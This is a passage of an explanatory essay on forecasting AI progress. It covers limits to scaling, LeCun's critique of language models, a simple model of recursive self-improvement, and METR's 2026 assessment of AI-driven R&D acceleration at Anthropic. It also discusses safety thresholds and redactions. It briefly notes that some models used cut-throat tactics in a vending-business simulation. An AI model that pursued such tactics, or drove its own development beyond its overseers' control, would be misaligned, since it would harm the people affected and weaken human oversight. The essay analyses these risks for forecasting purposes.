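Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on a handful of points. In one published experiment, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one. If OpenAI could do the same, reinforcement learning would be about as good a use of compute as letting models think for longer. The company had little reason to make this training more efficient while it used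 little compute, so it may well have done so since.

In the year after Ord's forecast, METR's time horizon kept doubling every few months. This is evidence against an early halt, but it leaves out cost. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, another of Ord's essays attributes much of the rise to drastically higher spending. But Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks. If an agent spends ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times as long, its cost per hour of human work replaced is the same. Redwood Research therefore thinks that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending.

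Both sides could be right about different periods. Companies went from ordinary answers to 30 times as much thinking within about a year, and none can repeat that jump every year. If prices keep falling, users can still afford somewhat more thinking each year at the same cost, though not five to ten times as much, because part of the price drop comes from models needing less text to begin with. Progress from extra thinking would then continue, but more slowly.

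### Whether language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the method is what limits current AI. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He expects other designs, which learn how the physical world behaves from video and similar data, to reach it. If he is right, progress would stall only until one of those designs worked.

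One of his arguments, from talks in 2023, is that a language model's answers are more likely to be wrong the longer they get. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. But in OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% as length increased a hundredfold. Reasoning models often go back and correct an earlier step, so the assumption that errors are permanent is wrong for them.

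His doubts about AI in the physical world have better support. According to Computer Weekly's summary of Stanford's 2026 figures, a leading model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, while people managed 90.1%. AI systems were also weak at learning from video and at household tasks. These results date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer models may do better.

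The claim is hard to test because developers keep adding to language models, which now also learn from images, are trained with reinforcement learning and use software tools. If LeCun means a program that only learns to predict text, then the slowdown in pre-training that Ord describes fits his view, and developers have already moved beyond such programs. If he means any system with a language model at its core, the claim is still open. A forecaster can watch the skills he considers out of reach. His case gets weaker if clock reading and learning from video improve as quickly as coding has, and stronger if they stall for several years while coding keeps improving quickly.

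### Human level as a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues against the more sweeping claim that systems trained on human writing must stop near human level because they can only imitate what people have already done. It gives the example of a text that lists a large number and then its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply two primes, but a model has to factor the number to predict the text correctly, which is far harder. Predicting human writing perfectly would therefore take more than human ability, though no model comes close to doing so.

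Imitation does seem to hold systems back in practice. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, only by having it play itself. For comparison, they trained a similar network on human experts' games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero soon beat it at Go. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

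Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Language models can also surpass human results on problems where a program can check the answer. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also extends to larger matrices dates from 1969 and needs 49.

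The claim is stronger where no program can check the work. People then have to judge the model's output, and training can improve that output only as far as they can tell better from worse. Readers can often recognise a good essay that they could not have written, so this limit is probably somewhat above human performance. METR's staff could tell that the evaluations that models designed were not useful, but they might not be able to rank two designs that were both better than their own.

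Human level isn't a physical limit either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the electricity that AI data centres can draw would power about 1.5 billion brains. Some tasks do have a ceiling. No system can beat a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses or predict the weather on a given day a year ahead. Other tasks, such as proving theorems or designing chips, have no known ceiling near what people do now. Capabilities could therefore stop close to human level in some fields and far above it in others.

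## Judging whether AI is speeding up its own development

Limits on chips, money and methods would slow AI progress, but AI could also speed it up by doing more of the research that produces better AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. A simple extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it at the same rate. If AI contributes more to research as it improves, extending a curve that fits every past result will underestimate future progress.

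AI companies already use AI for much of their own work. The result could be a small gain, a faster but steady pace, or a runaway process in which each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple model shows what separates a runaway from a process that fades. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Let E be all the research effort so far, and suppose that

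S = E^r

The return on research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling software quality doubles the research those chips do per month.

To double S, the AI researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. They also work twice as fast after each doubling. The time per doubling is therefore multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2, which is below 1 when r is above 1. The table shows one case on each side of that threshold, both starting with a doubling that takes a year.

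| Doubling of software quality | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 96 |

With r = 2, four doublings take 31 months, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. This is the hyperbolic growth described in the first section, and it cannot continue that long. With r = 0.5, four doublings take 15 years, and software improves without limit but by the same absolute amount each year. With r = 1, every doubling takes a year, so growth is exponential.

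AI doesn't yet do all the research, and experiments need chips as well as ideas. If doubling software quality multiplies research effort by only 2^φ, progress accelerates only when the strength of the loop, L = r × φ, is above 1. As AI takes over more of the work, φ rises, so L could stay below 1 for years and then exceed it. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR asked whether AI's feedback on research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

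A loop below the threshold still matters as long as developers keep adding chips and staff. Suppose these additions alone make research effort grow at a steady rate g. If G is the long-run growth rate of software quality, then

G = r × (g + φ × G), which gives G = r × g / (1 − L)

A loop of strength L multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − L), so progress is 1.25 times as fast at a strength of 0.2 and twice as fast at 0.5. Neither strength produces a runaway, and in both cases progress would fade if the additions stopped.

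### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of this effect so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, for a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

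The researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and examined figures on training compute, headcount, code, AI use and algorithmic efficiency. They also saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The interviews followed an agreed list of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, according to METR passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

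Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of the result comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

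The estimate also depends on how the researchers analysed the scores, ranging from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9 across reasonable choices. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the Anthropic-only estimate the better guide.

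Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. At 1.3 times, a year now brings as much progress as about 16 months did before, and at 3 times, as much as three years did.

The figure could be too high, partly because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20% higher, the speed-up would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. The AECI also concentrates on work that a computer can check, and models are saturating many of its tests. METR notes that the figure could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

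### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and calls this guess substantially uncertain.

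For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might. In the simple model, φ is well below its value under full automation, but it may soon rise.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

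Suppose half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% of the original time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would finish only twice as fast.

Survey results also depend on the exact questions. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from its models was low. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

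Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to test an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. If the claim were literally true, Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Mythos was announced, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

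Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred a larger effect from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as useful as before and applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Other METR staff disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because agents may write longer code for the same purpose.

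Money may also explain part of what METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also pays for the computing its agents use to write code and run experiments. If it gives them far more computing, research can speed up even if the agents are no better. Much of the money comes from customers, and better models bring in more revenue, which pays for computing that helps build better models. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026.

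This commercial loop depends on spending that cannot keep growing this fast for long. Much as Ord did, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after METR's January update, forecast that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute budgets, which it predicted for 2026 or 2027.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone cause runaway acceleration. He argues that each improvement is harder to find than the last and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the present pace, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, and he cites OpenAI's figures on its agents'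 success at real research tasks as evidence that the loop is weak.

If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to L, his estimate puts L between 0.1 and 0.2, and the simple model then gives a speed-up of 11% to 25%. METR's figures imply a larger effect. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives a speed-up of about 70%, which corresponds to an L of about 0.4. Such a loop would still have to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. The two estimates disagree about the size of the effect, but both are compatible with a loop that cannot yet sustain itself.

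The formula for L applies only once growth has settled, and AI's contribution is too recent for that. A single measurement of a doubled pace fits at least three histories:

- AI tools doubled research effort once. The pace doubles at first, but each new finding then adds less to a larger stock of past research. If other inputs double effort every year, the pace falls to 1.33 times the old rate after one year and 1.14 times after two.
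- The loop has a steady strength of about 0.5. The pace stays at twice the old rate for as long as spending keeps growing.
- The loop has crossed the threshold. The pace rises above twice the old rate and keeps rising, until something outside the model stops it.

METR's evidence on bottlenecks is relevant to this choice but doesn't settle it. METR saw no significant limits in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. It warns that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Before the study, METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, for much the same reasons as Naam.

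Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's study, and relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic. He noted in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His strongest point is that if r is well below 1, even AI systems that do all the research will not start a runaway on a fixed number of chips. METR has not published a direct measurement of r.

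### How forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Their most aggressive model, based on their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

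They forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All of the authors now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

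The update marked a sharp change from August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their forecasts as only slightly shorter than before. They had also stopped relying only on METR's time horizon to predict fully automated coding, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite horizon would. Their preferred method used the speed-up AI gives to software engineers. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, so that 1.5 became 0.5, estimated how fast the result doubles, and extended the trend to the level of full automation.

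In November they compared several methods for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
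| Keep only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error in the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would move several dates at once. One method also uses the kind of self-report that METR considers weak.

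The February date comes from the paper's full model, which allows further automation to speed up progress. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate means taking that estimate largely at face value. A forecaster who starts with a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 could instead ask how much more likely METR's result is if the speed-up is real than if it is not. If it is five times as likely, the chance rises to 17%. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 24. However, the 4% came from a model that may have been badly wrong. With a starting chance of 15%, the same ratio of five gives 47%.

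Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that these would overturn the main conclusions. They investigated why the results differed so much from their model's predictions but reached no firm answer. They note that staff may overstate their own productivity, and that the forecasts show slower progress when they also condition the model on a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

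thezvi takes a more moderate view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome, and argues that anyone who changed their forecast sharply had probably ignored what the companies were already saying. He also notes that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can produce very different dates.

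### What access to a laboratory can show

METR's access let it gather evidence that outsiders could not. It could include models in its analysis months before any release, check that training compute was not growing faster than before, and learn that AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than working alone. Outsiders can search public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration, as Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did in August. Those records show what people discover with released models, but they are only indirect evidence of how quickly a laboratory is building the next one.

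Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to estimate the return on research. METR published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss, and said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

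Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

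Other critics question how independent METR can be, because it needs the companies' cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR's position with that of bank examiners. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but readers can't check it themselves.

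The uncertainty has practical consequences because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI makes its research fast enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company said its models had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they have, based on her colleagues' results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold and agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A speed-up of 1.9 is close to the threshold of 2, but the 1.4 that METR found across all developers is well below it.

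Even without redactions, access could not show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company hired people, changed its methods and adopted new models at the same time, and there was no otherwise identical company without the new models to compare it with. A company could get closer to an answer by choosing at random which of several similar projects may use its newest model, then comparing how long they take. This would measure the effect on single projects, but not the benefit that one project's discoveries bring to the rest of the company.

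Repeating METR's measurement with the same tests in late 2027 would help to tell the three histories apart. If AI gave Anthropic a one-off doubling of research effort, the pace should have fallen to about 1.3 times the old rate by then. If the loop is steady, the pace should still be about double the old rate. A pace of at least three times the old rate would be much stronger evidence of a runaway than anything METR has measured so far, provided that spending had not also jumped. The present interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show a modest further rise, and the tests will be of little use if models already score near the maximum by then.

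## Why the same moment looks like infancy to some and maturity to others

People who follow AI closely changed their minds about its future twice between early 2025 and mid-2026. After the first reasoning models, many expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, within a few years. By autumn 2025 many thought progress was running out, but a few months later some of the same people thought it had never been faster. Meanwhile the ECI kept rising by about 14 points a year.

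### The swing of 2025–26

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The heads of AI companies had raised expectations that summer, and many users found the model only slightly better than its predecessors. More than 4,000 signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. He argued that pre-training had stopped producing large gains after GPT-4, and that developers were now refining finished models for particular tasks, which would bring only small improvements. By 23 August, a public radio programme carried by NSPR (2025) had also raised the question of a ceiling, in an introduction its host had asked ChatGPT to write.

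Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy*, published on 17 October, that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade. He called the figure an intuition based on some 15 years of watching how predictions in the field turned out. According to Roytburg (2025), the interview shocked the technology industry.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. In a few weeks, Andrej Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% to agents (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, 2026). In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Business Today, *Never felt this behind*, 2025).

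The table compares these and later steps with the highest ECI score any model had reached by each date, using Epoch AI's figures.

| Date | What happened | Highest ECI score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 17 October 2025 | Karpathy put working agents a decade away | 150.3 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 | 153.1 |
| Late December 2025 | Karpathy described feeling far behind | 155.1 |
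| 29 January 2026 | Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, explained why forecasts had lengthened | 155.1 |
| Late February 2026 | Karpathy stated that coding agents had worked since December | 156.2 |
| 3 July 2026 | Wiblin brought his forecast forward by about a year | 162.5 |

The pessimism had some basis in the latest results. The top score rose by only 0.3 points in the ten weeks before Karpathy's interview, compared with the 2.7 expected from the trend, and then by 4.8 in the next ten weeks. But the score had stayed flat for even longer between December 2024 and the end of March 2025, when optimism was near its peak.

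GPT-5 was on trend. Epoch AI found that its time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. Given the release dates, both increases amount to a doubling about every six months. GPT-5 also scored 24 points more than GPT-4 on the ECI, but only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so users who had kept up with new models already had about 90% of the improvement.

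Newport was right that developers had changed their method. He acknowledged that scores on specific benchmarks were still rising, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth in the best ECI score from April 2024 at almost twice its earlier rate. But he doubted that the new models were much more useful in practice, which an index of benchmarks can't settle. He quoted Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, who said he did not hear companies calling the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

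Claude Opus 4.5, the model that changed so many minds, did not stand out on the ECI either, scoring 149.97 to GPT-5's 150.00. METR's results were mixed. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On METR's original suite, the 50% horizon had doubled in the three and a half months since GPT-5, faster than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by only 11%. On the revised figures, the horizon grew 1.5-fold between the two models, less than the 1.8-fold expected from the trend.

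A steady rise in capability can feel sudden when it takes a model past the point where it becomes worth using. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, cutting its error rate from 2% to 1% per step raises its success on a 100-step task from 13% to 37%. That is just above the one-third success rate at which the agent in the earlier example, where a person checked its work, began to save time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) offers this kind of explanation for December 2025.

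Programmers reached that point at different times, depending on their work. Armin Ronacher writes in *A Year Of Vibes* (2025) that he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" in June 2025, half a year before Karpathy. Karpathy had been writing an unusual program from scratch, and agents kept misreading it as more conventional code.

Part of Karpathy's reversal also came from a change of subject. In October he was talking about agents that could replace an employee or intern, and he was already using coding agents every day. Simon Willison pointed out at the time, in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*, that coding agents, which run software tools in a loop, had already arrived. Karpathy's February 2026 statement, quoted in Willison (2026), was only about coding agents. In October Karpathy had also complained that agents couldn't remember what people told them, and Wiblin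 saw no progress on that in the meantime.

Forecasts changed with the mood. Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded in January, that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in a year. One reason he gave was that much of the recent progress had come from letting models think for longer, at a rising cost. In July he partly withdrew that explanation, because Redwood Research had found that agents' costs stayed at about 3% of the cost of a person doing the same task. He also counted faster revenue growth and the earlier arrival of useful agents as reasons to expect AGI sooner, and poor results on messy real-world work as a reason to expect it later. The growth in time horizons did not change his forecast, because he had expected it.

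### What the two words assume

A doctor can tell that a child one metre tall has reached about 60% of adult height, because many other children have already grown up. There is no comparable record of AI reaching its final capabilities, so any judgement of its current stage depends on an assumption about where it will end up. People who say AI is in its infancy expect much more capable systems to follow, while people who call it mature expect little further improvement.

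How far along a trend is depends on how long it will last as well as on its age. A seven-year-old trend is in its infancy if it lasts 70 years and near its end if it lasts eight.

People who agree about where AI will end up can still disagree about whether it is in its infancy or near maturity. Suppose everyone knew that the time horizon would level off at one working year, or 2,000 hours, and that it is now 40 hours. Measured in hours, AI has covered 2% of the distance, which sounds like infancy. But the horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2's two seconds, and fewer than six doublings remain, so measured in doublings AI is almost three quarters of the way there. After Newport's article, *The New Yorker* (2025) asked whether AI might be closer to its end state than to its beginning. In this example it is, but only if progress is measured in doublings.

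"Immature" and "mature" also have looser meanings that don't involve an endpoint. People often call AI immature because it makes silly mistakes, which anyone can check today. Those mistakes may not disappear, since a technology can stop improving while it is still clumsy. "Mature" can mean that a method no longer brings large gains, which was Newport's claim about pre-training. Large gains can resume when developers find another method, as they did with reasoning.

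### The worst AI anyone will ever use

In his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick advises readers to assume that the AI they have today is the worst they will ever use. The advice implies that the best available system will not get worse. This is a fairly safe assumption, because a trained model is a file that its developer can keep, and researchers don't forget how they made it.

The saying that today's AI is the worst we will ever use implies nothing about how much better AI will get. It would be true if capability were growing exponentially, or if it were already at 99% of its ceiling. An engineer in 1976 could have said correctly that the air speed record would never fall, but the record has not risen in the half century since.

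Users can also lose capabilities they already have. Airline passengers could cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until Concorde retired in 2003. Some ChatGPT users preferred GPT-4o, but OpenAI replaced it. Wiblin notes that some recent models earn less than older ones on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, because their developers trained them not to use cut-throat tactics. Developers may also withdraw models that are too expensive to run or too dangerous to offer.

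The saying is useful advice against permanently rejecting AI because it once failed at something. But someone deciding whether to learn a skill that AI is bad at today needs to know how fast AI is improving at it, which the saying doesn't cover.

### Experiments on judging growth

People are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer below 10% of the correct value. Faster growth led to larger errors. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people who dealt with growth processes in their daily lives did no better.

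Later studies found the same bias. Wagenaar and Han Timmers showed in 1978 that giving people more data points did not improve their answers. In 2016, Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans questions about compound growth, paid them for accuracy, and estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found in March 2020 that Americans perceived the spread of Covid-19 as linear. Warning people about the bias improved their judgement in that study, unlike in the 1975 one.

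The same mistake is easy to make with METR's figures. If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by 20 hours in the last 3.6 months. Someone who expects it to grow by another 20 hours every 3.6 months forecasts about 107 hours a year from now, while continued doubling gives about 400.

However, these experiments had a correct answer only because the researchers chose an exponential series or asked about compound growth. It is not known whether AI's growth will stay exponential, so someone who guesses low out of habit could turn out to be right. The bias also depends on the scale, because people extend straight lines well. Progress on the ECI is roughly a straight line, and so is the growth in time horizons when forecasters plot it on a logarithmic scale.

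Exponential growth bias also cannot explain the disappointment with GPT-5. People who underestimate exponential growth should be pleasantly surprised by each new model, but in August 2025 people had expected more than the trend delivered. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the story that AI had hit a wall to those expectations.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some were asked how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered, so 30-year-olds, for example, expected less change than 40-year-olds reported. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time,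 but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

A similar illusion could affect judgements of AI. It is easier to list what models have learned to do since 2022 than to picture abilities that don't exist yet, so people may underestimate how much change is still to come. The study didn't test this, because its participants were judging themselves. More importantly, the researchers could call the belief an illusion only because they could compare participants with older people, and there is no more mature AI to compare today's models with. Expecting little further change can also be correct, as it would have been for the air speed record in 1976.

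The finding that applies best to AI is that people of 18 and people of 68 both felt that most of their changes were behind them. The feeling therefore did not show how much change remained. If people feel the same way about AI at every stage, the feeling is not evidence that AI is at a late stage. It can still be right, sometimes for years, as it was during the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed after unmet promises.

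### People who are judging different AI

Two people who disagree about how advanced AI is may have seen very different systems, or the same system at different work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, described in Wiblin's July episode, is an example of the second case. On GDPval, a set of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred a human's answer to the model's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which gives a model a month's worth of messy office work with thousands of files, Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. People would probably call AI mature if they looked at GDPval and a beginner if they looked at AA-Briefcase.

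Mona, an AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a real café in Stockholm, shows the same unevenness. It arranged electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. The café's balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many new cafés fail under human managers too, so the loss is weaker evidence about AI than the egg order. Wiblin regrets that no test shows whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is growing or shrinking, since that would bear directly on where capabilities might end up.

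Small, frequent releases make progress harder to see. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 models in turn held the highest ECI score among reasoning models, and the record rose by almost 26 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The average step was just over two points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model is about five points wide. Someone who tried every record-holder would barely notice each improvement, while someone who tried only the oldest and the newest would see a large jump. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) took OpenAI's run of smaller releases before GPT-5 as a sign that innovation had slowed, but spreading the same gain over more releases would produce the same pattern.

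Many people have only tried AI briefly. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had used it, but only 23% used it regularly. The share of workers who never used it at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Someone who gave up on AI after trying GPT-4o in late 2024 was judging a model with an ECI score of 129, while the best score by June 2026 was 162.

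Current users may also have a weaker model than they realise. In April 2026 Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, although many people would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026 for quick answers, scores 143.6 on the ECI, a level the best models passed in March 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scores 161.7.

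Heavy users can be misled in the other direction. Karpathy observed that progress has been fastest in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the result and business customers pay well. A programmer who uses the best coding agent all day sees AI at its strongest and may assume it is improving as fast at everything else.

Developers also hold some models back. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which people using only its public models could not have anticipated. At the current pace, if a company keeps a model private for six months, its staff are using a model about seven ECI points ahead of the public's. They may sincerely think public opinion is out of date, and outsiders cannot check whether they are right.

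### Who gains from each view

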